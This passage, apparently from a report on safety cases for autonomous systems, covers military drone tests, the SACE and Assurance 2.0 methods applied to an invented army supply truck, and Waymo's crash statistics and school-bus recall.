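The Air Force is applying this work to Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Its main competitor is Anduril's YFQ-44A. Neither has a cockpit, so neither can carry a safety pilot as the X-62A does. As an intermediate step, DARPA and the Air Force have converted several F-16s to fly under AI control, and King (2026) reports that one of them was flying with an agent in July 2026.

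The YFQ-42A's software has two layers. A "mission autonomy" program, the AI pilot, uses a human operator's basic directions to decide on manoeuvres. A separate autopilot does the basic flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes this division.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. A joint review by the Air Force and General Atomics found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and flights had resumed by 21 May. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's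 president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. General Atomics' statement does not explain how the error got through ground tests and the previous eight months of flights.

The fault was therefore in the layer that would normally be trusted. A monitor that checked only the AI pilot's commands would not have helped, because its backup would have relied on the same autopilot. The monitor's predictions would also have been unreliable if the aircraft did not respond as its model assumed. Just after take-off, the aircraft has hardly any height in which to recover, even if the backup works perfectly. An assurance case for a CCA needs evidence about the autopilot as well as the AI, including how the autopilot behaves with different loads of fuel and weapons.

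In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the programme, said the response to the crash justified the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". There is a good case for losing an uncrewed prototype over empty desert if that reveals a fault before the aircraft enters service. But the strategy reduces operational risk only as far as testing finds the faults, and the programme was moving quickly. The Air Force awarded its first production contracts four weeks after flights resumed (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*).

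Weapons tests have followed the same staged approach as the dogfights. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. They then used a simulated environment to check that the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands exactly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In July 2026 it fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, which Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports was the first live shot by a CCA. The YFQ-42A has now fired one from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

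A digital target is a sensible way to test whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and the data link works, but it cannot show whether the system would recognise a friendly aircraft in the wrong place. For now, people make that judgement. The Aviationist's *Here’s Our First Look At The YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone* (2026) reports that a human keeps authority over weapons release throughout development and testing. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, covered in a later section, would govern approval for any greater autonomy.

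By September 2026, the YFQ-42A had begun flying with crewed fighters, but full trials of CCAs and crewed fighters working in teams were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). That autumn, Air Force officials announced that they intended to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

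## The York method for building a safety case

A monitor like the one on the X-62A supplies only part of the evidence for a safety case. The developers still have to show that they chose the right limits, that the rest of the machine works, and that they looked for hazards the monitor does not cover. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the University of York's method for doing this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE divides the work into eight stages, each of which ends with a written part of the safety case.

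An invented example shows how the stages fit together. An army base wants an uncrewed truck to carry food and spare parts along its service roads at up to 15 miles per hour. People walk on the same roads, and the truck must stop for them.

### The eight stages

| Stage | What the developers do | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, its operating domain and the scenarios it will meet there | It drives itself but people load it; service roads, day and night, visibility of at least 25 metres |
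| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find decisions that could lead to harm | A person is in the truck's path and the truck keeps its speed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Write safety requirements for the whole system's behaviour | The truck stops at least 2 metres short of a person |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide these requirements among the parts | The sensors detect a person from at least 15 metres |
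| 5. Design | Choose a design and justify it | Either the camera or the lidar can trigger the brakes |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for new dangers that the design creates | Low sun blinds the camera |
| 7. Operation outside the domain | Plan for conditions the system was not built for | Fog comes down during a trip |
| 8. Verification | Gather evidence that the system meets its requirements | Test encounters, braking trials and proofs |

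The 15 metres in Stage 4 follows from the truck's speed. At 15 miles per hour, it covers 3.4 metres in the half-second it needs to react, and then 9 metres while braking on a wet road at 2.5 metres per second squared. Adding a 2-metre margin brings the total to a little over 14 metres.

The safety case depends heavily on how finely the developers describe the operating domain, but every extra distinction adds combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls". Its lidar may not detect a translucent wall, so the description has to include what the walls are made of. For the truck, "people" is too coarse a category, because soldiers may wear camouflage or lie in the road to repair a vehicle.

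In Stage 2, the developers take each decision the truck makes and compare what is on the road with what the software has detected. If the software correctly detects a person, keeping the same speed leads to a collision, slowing down makes the collision less severe, and stopping protects the person but may block the road. If it doesn't detect the person, it cannot choose to steer around them. If it detects someone who isn't there, a sudden stop may cause the vehicle behind to hit the truck.

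SACE does not define how safe is safe enough, so developers have to. When the UK's Law Commission asked the public about self-driving cars, none of the three standards it offered won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver.

A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. In Stage 6, analysts look for such failures by applying a list of prompt words to each component. For a detector, "part of" suggests that it might recognise only part of an object, as when Cruise's lidars picked up only the injured woman's raised leg. "Erroneous but credible" suggests that it might report a wrong but plausible position. If the developers change the design in response, they have to repeat the analysis.

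### When the truck leaves its operating domain

A system can leave its domain because conditions change suddenly, or because its software misses the boundary or detects it too late. The software may also detect the boundary in time but have nobody to hand over to. Stage 7 covers all these cases.

Suppose fog comes down while the truck is driving. Its domain requires visibility of at least 25 metres, but the truck's visibility reading may be up to 30 per cent too high. The fog may also thicken by a metre per second, and the truck needs five seconds to process the reading and stop. The true visibility must therefore be at least 30 metres when the truck takes the reading. Because 30 metres could be read as 39, the truck has to stop at any reading below 39 metres. Hawkins and colleagues recommend margins of this kind, and describe a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but whose limit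 is set at 12 km/h.

The truck will do less useful work because of the margin, since it will often stop in fog it could have handled. It will also keep stopping and starting if the reading hovers around 39 metres, so the developers might require five minutes of readings above 50 metres before it sets off again.

The developers have to check that the truck recognises the boundary when it approaches from inside, crosses it, approaches from outside and re-enters. The truck can be inside or outside its domain and driving itself or not, which gives four states, and the developers also examine all 12 moves between them. Two of these moves should never happen because the truck would switch to autonomous driving outside its domain.

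They then choose a "minimum risk strategy" for the time outside. Handing control to a person can be dangerous, because Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take about 35 seconds to steer a car steadily after taking over. The truck would travel 235 metres in that time, so it should stop before it calls an operator. Stopping can be dangerous too, for example across the exit of the fire station, or on the road to the shelters during a rocket attack. The developers therefore need a list of places where the truck must not stop, and a plan for reaching somewhere safer.

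The people who accept a risk are often not those who bear it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers judge whether a car's risk is acceptable, but passengers and other road users may get hurt. On the base, a commander would accept the risk on behalf of everyone who walks there. SACE requires developers to record who has accepted which risks. The method cannot make the analysis complete, because analysts can consider only the outside conditions they imagine.

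### The part that learns

The truck's camera uses a neural network to recognise people. SACE leaves such components to companion guidance from York, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which has six stages of its own. The developers start with the component's requirement from the wider safety analysis, which in this case is to detect a person from 15 metres. They turn this into measurable requirements for the network's accuracy and for how well it copes with changes such as rain or dusk.

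The next stage deals with the data. As the first section explained, a network has no written specification beyond its examples. AMLAS partly fills this gap by making the developers write requirements for the examples. The examples have to be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. A requirement for the truck might be that the images include people lying down, at every distance up to 40 metres, by day and night. The developers then train the network, justify their choices, and test it on data they did not use in training. Finally, they check that it still works inside the truck, with the real camera and computer.

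With this method, a reviewer can see, for example, that nobody collected pictures of people in snow camouflage, and ask why. But a case nobody thinks of, such as a man carrying a mattress, will be missing from the requirements, the training images and the test images.

### What verification has to show

The July 2026 version of SACE changed Stage 8 more than any other stage. Developers first write a strategy explaining how their tests and proofs together provide enough evidence, and then a plan listing each test and the reason for it. They also keep a log of what they did, including problems and how they fixed them.

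The developers have to show that the system passed its tests, that they ran enough of the right tests and ran them properly, and that the test vehicle and surroundings were close enough to the real ones. The tests should cover every requirement, combinations of features of the operating domain, the expected scenarios, and rare cases such as two soldiers carrying a ladder across the road.

If the developers use a mathematical proof, they also have to argue that the proved property matches the requirement and that the model matches the real truck. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proofs cautiously and alongside tests.

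SACE does not specify how many tests are enough. Two teams could follow all eight stages and reach different conclusions about the same truck, so a reviewer has to judge each team's reasoning as well as check that the documents exist.

### The truck's safety case

The main claim is that the truck is acceptably safe for people on foot when it drives on the base's service roads in visibility of at least 25 metres. The base defines "acceptably safe" as failing to stop for a person in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. The claim rests on six subclaims.

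| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have found the important ways in which the truck could hit someone | Hazard analysis, independent review and a month of watching how people use the roads | Nobody considered mechanics who lie under parked vehicles with their legs in the road |
| The sensors detect a person in the truck's path from at least 15 metres | The AMLAS case, lidar trials and 10,000 test encounters without a miss | Few people in the tests were lying down or wearing camouflage |
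| The truck stops within 13 metres of detecting a person | 500 braking trials with a full load, on wet and dry roads | Tanks leave mud on one of the roads |
| The truck slows to 5 mph wherever parked vehicles could hide someone | Test drives and a survey to check the map | Drivers park in new places, or someone alters the map |
| The truck stops somewhere safe if visibility falls too low | Fog trials and the Stage 7 analysis | Smoke from an exercise thickens faster than fog |
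| An attacker cannot make the other claims false | Security analysis and a six-week red-team trial | The red team had no access to the computer that stores the map |

The truck has a speed limit near parked vehicles because someone may step out much less than 15 metres ahead. At 5 miles per hour, it stops in about 2 metres even on a wet road.

### Ten thousand encounters without a miss

By the rule of three, 10,000 encounters without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that the truck misses fewer than one person in about 3,300. If it meets 200 people a day, it could still miss one every 17 days, while the base's limit is one every 500 days. To support that limit by testing alone, the developers would need 300,000 encounters without a miss.

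Even the weaker result assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the base. If people lying down make up one per cent of real encounters, a representative test of 10,000 encounters includes only 100 of them and could fail to reveal a miss rate of 3 per cent for that group. Forty volunteers who each walk in front of the truck 250 times also provide much less information than 10,000 different people.

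In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the authors explain how other evidence can strengthen the result. By the formula in the first section, an observer with no other information should give another 100,000 clean encounters only a one in 11 chance. Suppose instead that the design, reviews and proofs had already made the observer 95 per cent confident that the truck has no fault that could cause a miss. Let x be the chance that a truck with such a fault would still pass 10,000 encounters. After the clean test, the chance that the truck will pass another 10,000k encounters is

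(0.95 + 0.05x^(k+1)) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The observer doesn't know x, so takes the value that gives the lowest answer. That answer is 98.7 per cent for another 10,000 encounters and 96.4 per cent for another 100,000. The test added little, since the observer had started at 95 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional software. The truck's developers would find it hard to justify 95 per cent confidence that a neural network never misses anyone. They could make a better case for a simple lidar check that stops the truck for any large object ahead, whether or not the network recognises it.

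### An altered map and a replayed camera feed

Suppose an attacker deletes a vehicle park from the truck's map. The truck now passes the parked vehicles at 15 miles per hour, and a soldier steps out 5 metres ahead. The sensors detect the soldier immediately and the brakes work as tested, but on a wet road the truck is still doing more than 13 miles per hour when it hits him. The results of the 10,000 encounters are still correct, but the truck had the correct map in those encounters.

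An attacker who controls the camera's connection can instead replay a recording of an empty road. The network correctly detects no people in the pictures. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the lidar may still stop the truck, unless the attacker also floods it with laser pulses, as in the experiments described earlier. If the designers had required both sensors to agree, to reduce false alarms, the replayed pictures alone would keep the truck from braking.

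A security-informed safety case treats such attacks as causes of hazards alongside faults and accidents. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the analysis behind such a case on their self-driving golf cart. They followed the data passing between its components, asked what would happen if each item were missing or wrong, and included malicious acts among the possible causes. They assumed an expert attacker, since anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. For example, broken hardware or someone tampering with the lens might cause a missing camera image, which could make the cart keep stopping unexpectedly. False data sent to the part that sets the target speed could make it drive into obstacles its lidar had already detected.

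They recommended checking that the camera's pictures are arriving and are of good quality. A replayed recording would pass both checks, so the truck's developers also need proof that each picture is recent and comes from the right camera. The developers could also require a digital signature on every change to the map and make the truck slow down whenever its lidar detects parked vehicles, whatever the map shows. The security evidence also needs regular review, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that equipment that still works may have a shorter useful life as attackers improve.

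### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for writing safety cases. In many safety cases, the subclaims only suggest that the main claim is true. Under Assurance 2.0, they should imply it, as in a logical proof. The truck's six subclaims do not yet do this, because none of them covers hitting someone while reversing. Its developers would have to add a side-claim that the subclaims cover every way the truck could hit a person, and support it with evidence. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, so the uncertainty remains, but it is now in a single statement that a reviewer can challenge.

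Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of how well it does so is

[P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)]

where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. A truck that misses one person in 100,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 encounters. A truck that misses one in 1,000 would almost certainly fail, so the test separates these two with a score of nearly 1. But a truck that misses one in 10,000, ten times the base's limit, would pass 37 per cent of the time, which gives a score of only 0.42. For the claim that nobody can replay the camera feed, the score is zero, because the truck would pass just as often with an unprotected camera connection. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer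 rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact numbers, but the formula shows what to ask about each piece of evidence.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record a doubt about a safety case. A reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of the case. Until someone resolves the doubt, the software that displays the case treats that part, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. The developers either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or refine it into a specific defeater and investigate.

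A reviewer of the truck's case might suspect that the braking trials used an empty truck. If the test log shows a full load, the developers have refuted this defeater, and they keep it on file for later reviewers with the same doubt. Another reviewer might claim that the sensors miss people who are lying down. If new trials confirm this, the developers have to change the truck, for example by adding a lower lidar, or change the case. They can accept a confirmed defeater as a residual risk only if it is insignificant. For example, they might accept the risk that someone falls off a moving vehicle directly in front of the truck, if they can show that this hardly ever happens.

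*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that the developers have resolved 18 of 20 defeaters. But the notation does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and a team could improve its score by inventing easy ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording how serious each one is and why the team included or dismissed it. Someone still has to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough, and according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Assurance 2.0 leaves that decision to its users.

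### UL 4600

Koopman's UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a finished safety case must address and lets developers choose how to address them. SACE, by contrast, gives developers a sequence of work and a pattern for the argument. UL 4600 has long lists of prompts, including hazards that earlier teams overlooked and common mistakes in arguments. Developers may leave some items out if they explain why, but others are compulsory.

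SACE covers only the work before a system enters service, while UL 4600 also covers maintenance, updates and measurements in the field that show whether the case's claims still hold. If the truck's case assumes that people rarely lie in the road, the base would have to count how often they do. UL 4600 sets no acceptable accident rate and no minimum number of test miles, so a case can address every item and still describe an unsafe vehicle.

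The truck's developers could use SACE to build the safety case and UL 4600 to look for gaps in it. Waymo has its own structure, covered in the next section. UN regulations now require some manufacturers to submit a safety case.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence only about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting its safety. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or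 unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and notes that there is little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

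Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider outside reviewers a good defence, but reviewers usually look at a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Assurance 2.0 is meant to make developers challenge their own arguments throughout, by stating the opposite of each claim and asking whether the evidence fits it equally well. They also suggest writing a "countercase", a full argument that the main claim is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the authors' personal bias among the possible defeaters of a case.

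These replies answer much of Leveson's objection to one-sided arguments, and her own STPA is among the methods that Hawkins and colleagues recommend for Stage 7. They are less convincing about the developer's motives. A company that wants to sell its truck also decides which doubts to record, and it can write a weak countercase as easily as a weak case. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns that a case that hides its weaknesses is only a "paper exercise". The Nimrod team had a format for recording open hazards, and it recorded many but left them open. A truck developer with the same attitude could do the same in Assurance 2.0, unless someone independent had the power to keep the truck off the road.

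Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended that they be shorter and written by people who know the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

### When the machine is also the operator

Since Haddon-Cave's report, the British armed forces have made named senior people, called duty holders, responsible for risks to life. Their system divides the evidence in two. Engineers show that equipment is "safe to operate", while trainers and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Driving in Britain similarly requires a test certificate for the car and a licence for the driver.

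Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, is studying at Cranfield University how this could work for lethal autonomous weapons. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that the two kinds of evidence merge as a machine takes over its operator's decisions. Military trainers know how to examine a gunner but not a set of training data, and equipment engineers cannot assess learned behaviour with their usual software standards. The paper therefore proposes a third kind of approval, "safe to operate itself safely", alongside the existing checks on hardware and on the people who still work with the weapon.

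The process begins before the navy buys anything. Staff define what they need, map everything the weapon will interact with and assess the risks. They then decide whether to continue and whether the weapon needs to be autonomous. If the weapon passes, it receives only interim approval for a particular environment. Full approval depends on a long record of safe use, and the navy can withdraw it at any time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for aircraft. Early approval would have to cover only the first few months and the first few aircraft, and later approval could draw on the record of those aircraft.

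This suits a supply truck better than a weapon. At 200 encounters a day, the truck would add 73,000 to its record in a year, though a major software update would make that record less valuable. A weapon may go for years without firing at a real target, and its safe behaviour in exercises is weak evidence of how it would behave against an enemy trying to deceive it. Under the proposal, engineers would also check every computation "where reasonably practicable", but Spayne and colleagues acknowledge that a complex system typically contains billions.

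The model was still hypothetical when Spayne and colleagues published it in 2024, and they were testing it through interviews with duty holders, commanders and engineers. Most of the 20 people they had interviewed by then confused autonomy with ordinary automation. The researchers expect that some autonomous systems will never qualify, and that checking training data and risks will often cost more than the people the machine was supposed to replace. They would rather keep autonomy as a setting that an operator can turn up or down, mainly for emergencies such as the loss of the crew.

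## Waymo's safety case and its recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By June 2026 the taxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week (CleanTechnica, 2026, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*). Few companies have this much operating experience to compare with their safety case. The taxis have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. But Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and two of its repairs did not end the problem they were meant to fix.

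### How Waymo argues that the remaining risk is acceptable

Waymo published its method in 2023 in *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues. The main claim of the safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard phrase in the car industry. This claim allows for some residual risk, which Waymo has to show is reasonable.

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* summarises the method. It sorts hazards into three layers, here with invented examples:

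- Architectural hazards come from the design of the hardware and software, such as a single broken cable that disables both the main and the backup brakes.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives. It might pull out too close to a cyclist, for example, although every part works.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the fleet, for instance when nobody tells the cars that a road will be closed overnight.

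For each layer, Waymo needs acceptance criteria, which are the results a car must achieve before the company lets it drive without a human driver. The safety case has to justify these criteria and show that the car meets them. The criteria have to cover more than crash rate, because a car that ignored stop signs on empty roads could still have a low crash rate. Waymo's summary gives no numerical limits, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much risk the company considers reasonable.

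Waymo repeats the assessment when something important changes, such as the city or the vehicle. It also carries out what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment to judge whether the arguments support the claims and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A further check is whether staff follow the method in practice. These questions resemble those in Assurance 2.0 and have the same weakness when the developer answers them about its own product.

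### The attentive driver in simulation

An average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo therefore also compares its software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Engineers reconstruct a real crash, replace a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with NIEON, and calculate when it would brake or swerve. They then test Waymo's software in the same reconstruction. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

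This is a stricter test than a comparison with average drivers, but its result depends heavily on the reaction time the engineers give the model. Suppose a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a child appears 20 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in half a second stops just short of the child, while one who takes a second hits the child at about 21 miles per hour.

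The comparison with a human driver can also start too late. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. A simulation that begins when the child appears can compare reactions, but it doesn't test whether a careful person would already have slowed down because of the school and the parked cars.

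### What TÜV SÜD audited

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme and its remote assistance. According to Waymo, the auditors read the policies that govern the safety case, from writing a claim to finding evidence for it, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. The auditors confirmed that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

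Remote assistants give a car information about scenes it cannot interpret with confidence, but the car stays in control. The auditors examined the assistants' training and practice during a site visit of several days and compared them with another of the consortium's guides.

The audits covered procedures. Waymo's account does not describe the auditors testing a car, recalculating a crash rate or judging whether the acceptance criteria were strict enough. A company can follow a sound procedure and still overlook a fault. That month, for example, Waymo was installing a repair for cars that had driven past stopped school buses. The audits are useful evidence that Waymo manages its claims in an orderly way, but they do little to show that a particular version of the software is safe.

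### Crash rates to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas that the company analyses: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include every crash of the given type, regardless of fault.

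For each type, Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes this represents, so a reader can estimate the totals. For example, if 55 fewer crashes is a 95 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had about three. The row for injury crashes is less exact because the number avoided comes from Loupia and the percentage comes from Waymo (2026), which covers the period to March.

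| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 | 78–86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 | 79–84% |

The intervals are rough calculations from these totals. They allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human rate. The range for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, chance cannot explain the reduction.

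Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. Waymo's June analysis was the first to include Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious injury or death and Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of having no such crashes.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

A human benchmark is only fair if it covers the same mix of streets as the taxis. Suppose that human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and that they drive the same distance in each. Their average across the city is four. If a company's taxis do 80 per cent of their driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 5.2. A taxi rate of 4.2 would be above the city average, but 19 per cent below the rate for people driving on the same mix of streets.

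In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching vehicle types, road types and locations. They took the human crashes from police reports and the distances from state traffic data. Their study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

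Crash reporting is harder to match between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, while people often settle a minor bump without calling the police. Researchers can adjust the human figures for this, but the result depends on the adjustment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers, but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. Reporting differs less for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. In June 2025 Waymo changed its public website to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

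Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains very little of the difference in insurance claims between them and human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of claims over 25.3 million miles, which compared Waymo with all drivers and with recent human-driven models that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers. Compared with the newer cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

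Waymo's researchers produced much of this evidence, sometimes with the insurer Swiss Re. In July 2026 an outside body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 64 crashes instead of 203, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

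The result varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Austin was an exception, judging by the headline of CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026) was sceptical of the whole comparison in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, because crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

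*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the benchmark problem by comparing the mix of crash types without using mileage. If one type of crash declines proportionally more than crashes overall, its share of all crashes falls. The study's findings agree with the mileage studies on this point, but its method cannot show whether autonomous cars crash less often overall.

Counting crashes regardless of fault makes the comparison less open to argument, though it also mixes crashes caused by the taxi with those caused by other people. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 of the worst crashes in data up to mid-2025. In the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving software error.

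Waymo described the human benchmark for its data up to December 2025 as covering surface streets, meaning ordinary roads rather than freeways. A low crash rate against that benchmark therefore does not show how the cars behave on freeways, which is the most important gap for the recalls. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit.

### What the miles can say about deaths

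Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because deaths alone are too rare to compare. Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At those rates, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so between zero and three of them were fatal.

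Even with no deaths, Waymo's distance so far would be just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With three deaths, their formula requires about 711 million miles, which Waymo would take two more years to reach at 4 million miles a week, without another death. These figures use the national death rate, so Waymo would have to drive further if deaths are rarer on city streets.

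The large fall in serious injuries makes it plausible that deaths have fallen too, since the same kinds of collision cause both. But this inference is weaker for failures that could kill people without having first caused many injuries, such as driving at speed into a lane where people are repairing the road.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo's data start in September 2020, and the company introduced a sixth generation of its driving system in 2026, so most of the record comes from software that its taxis no longer use.

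### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus and past its extended stop arm, close to children getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

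Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault the company had already found. The cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could misclassify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

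The feature had caused no such problem before, and the new prediction method was presumably meant as an improvement. The two were dangerous only in combination, which is the kind of fault that STPA is designed to find. Engineers who tested each separately could easily have missed the danger.

On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo noticed this through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October. A committee decided on 30 October to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions. Its Safety Board then considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, among other information, and decided on 2 December to file a recall covering 3,067 driving systems.

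Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025). The company believed its updates would solve the problem.

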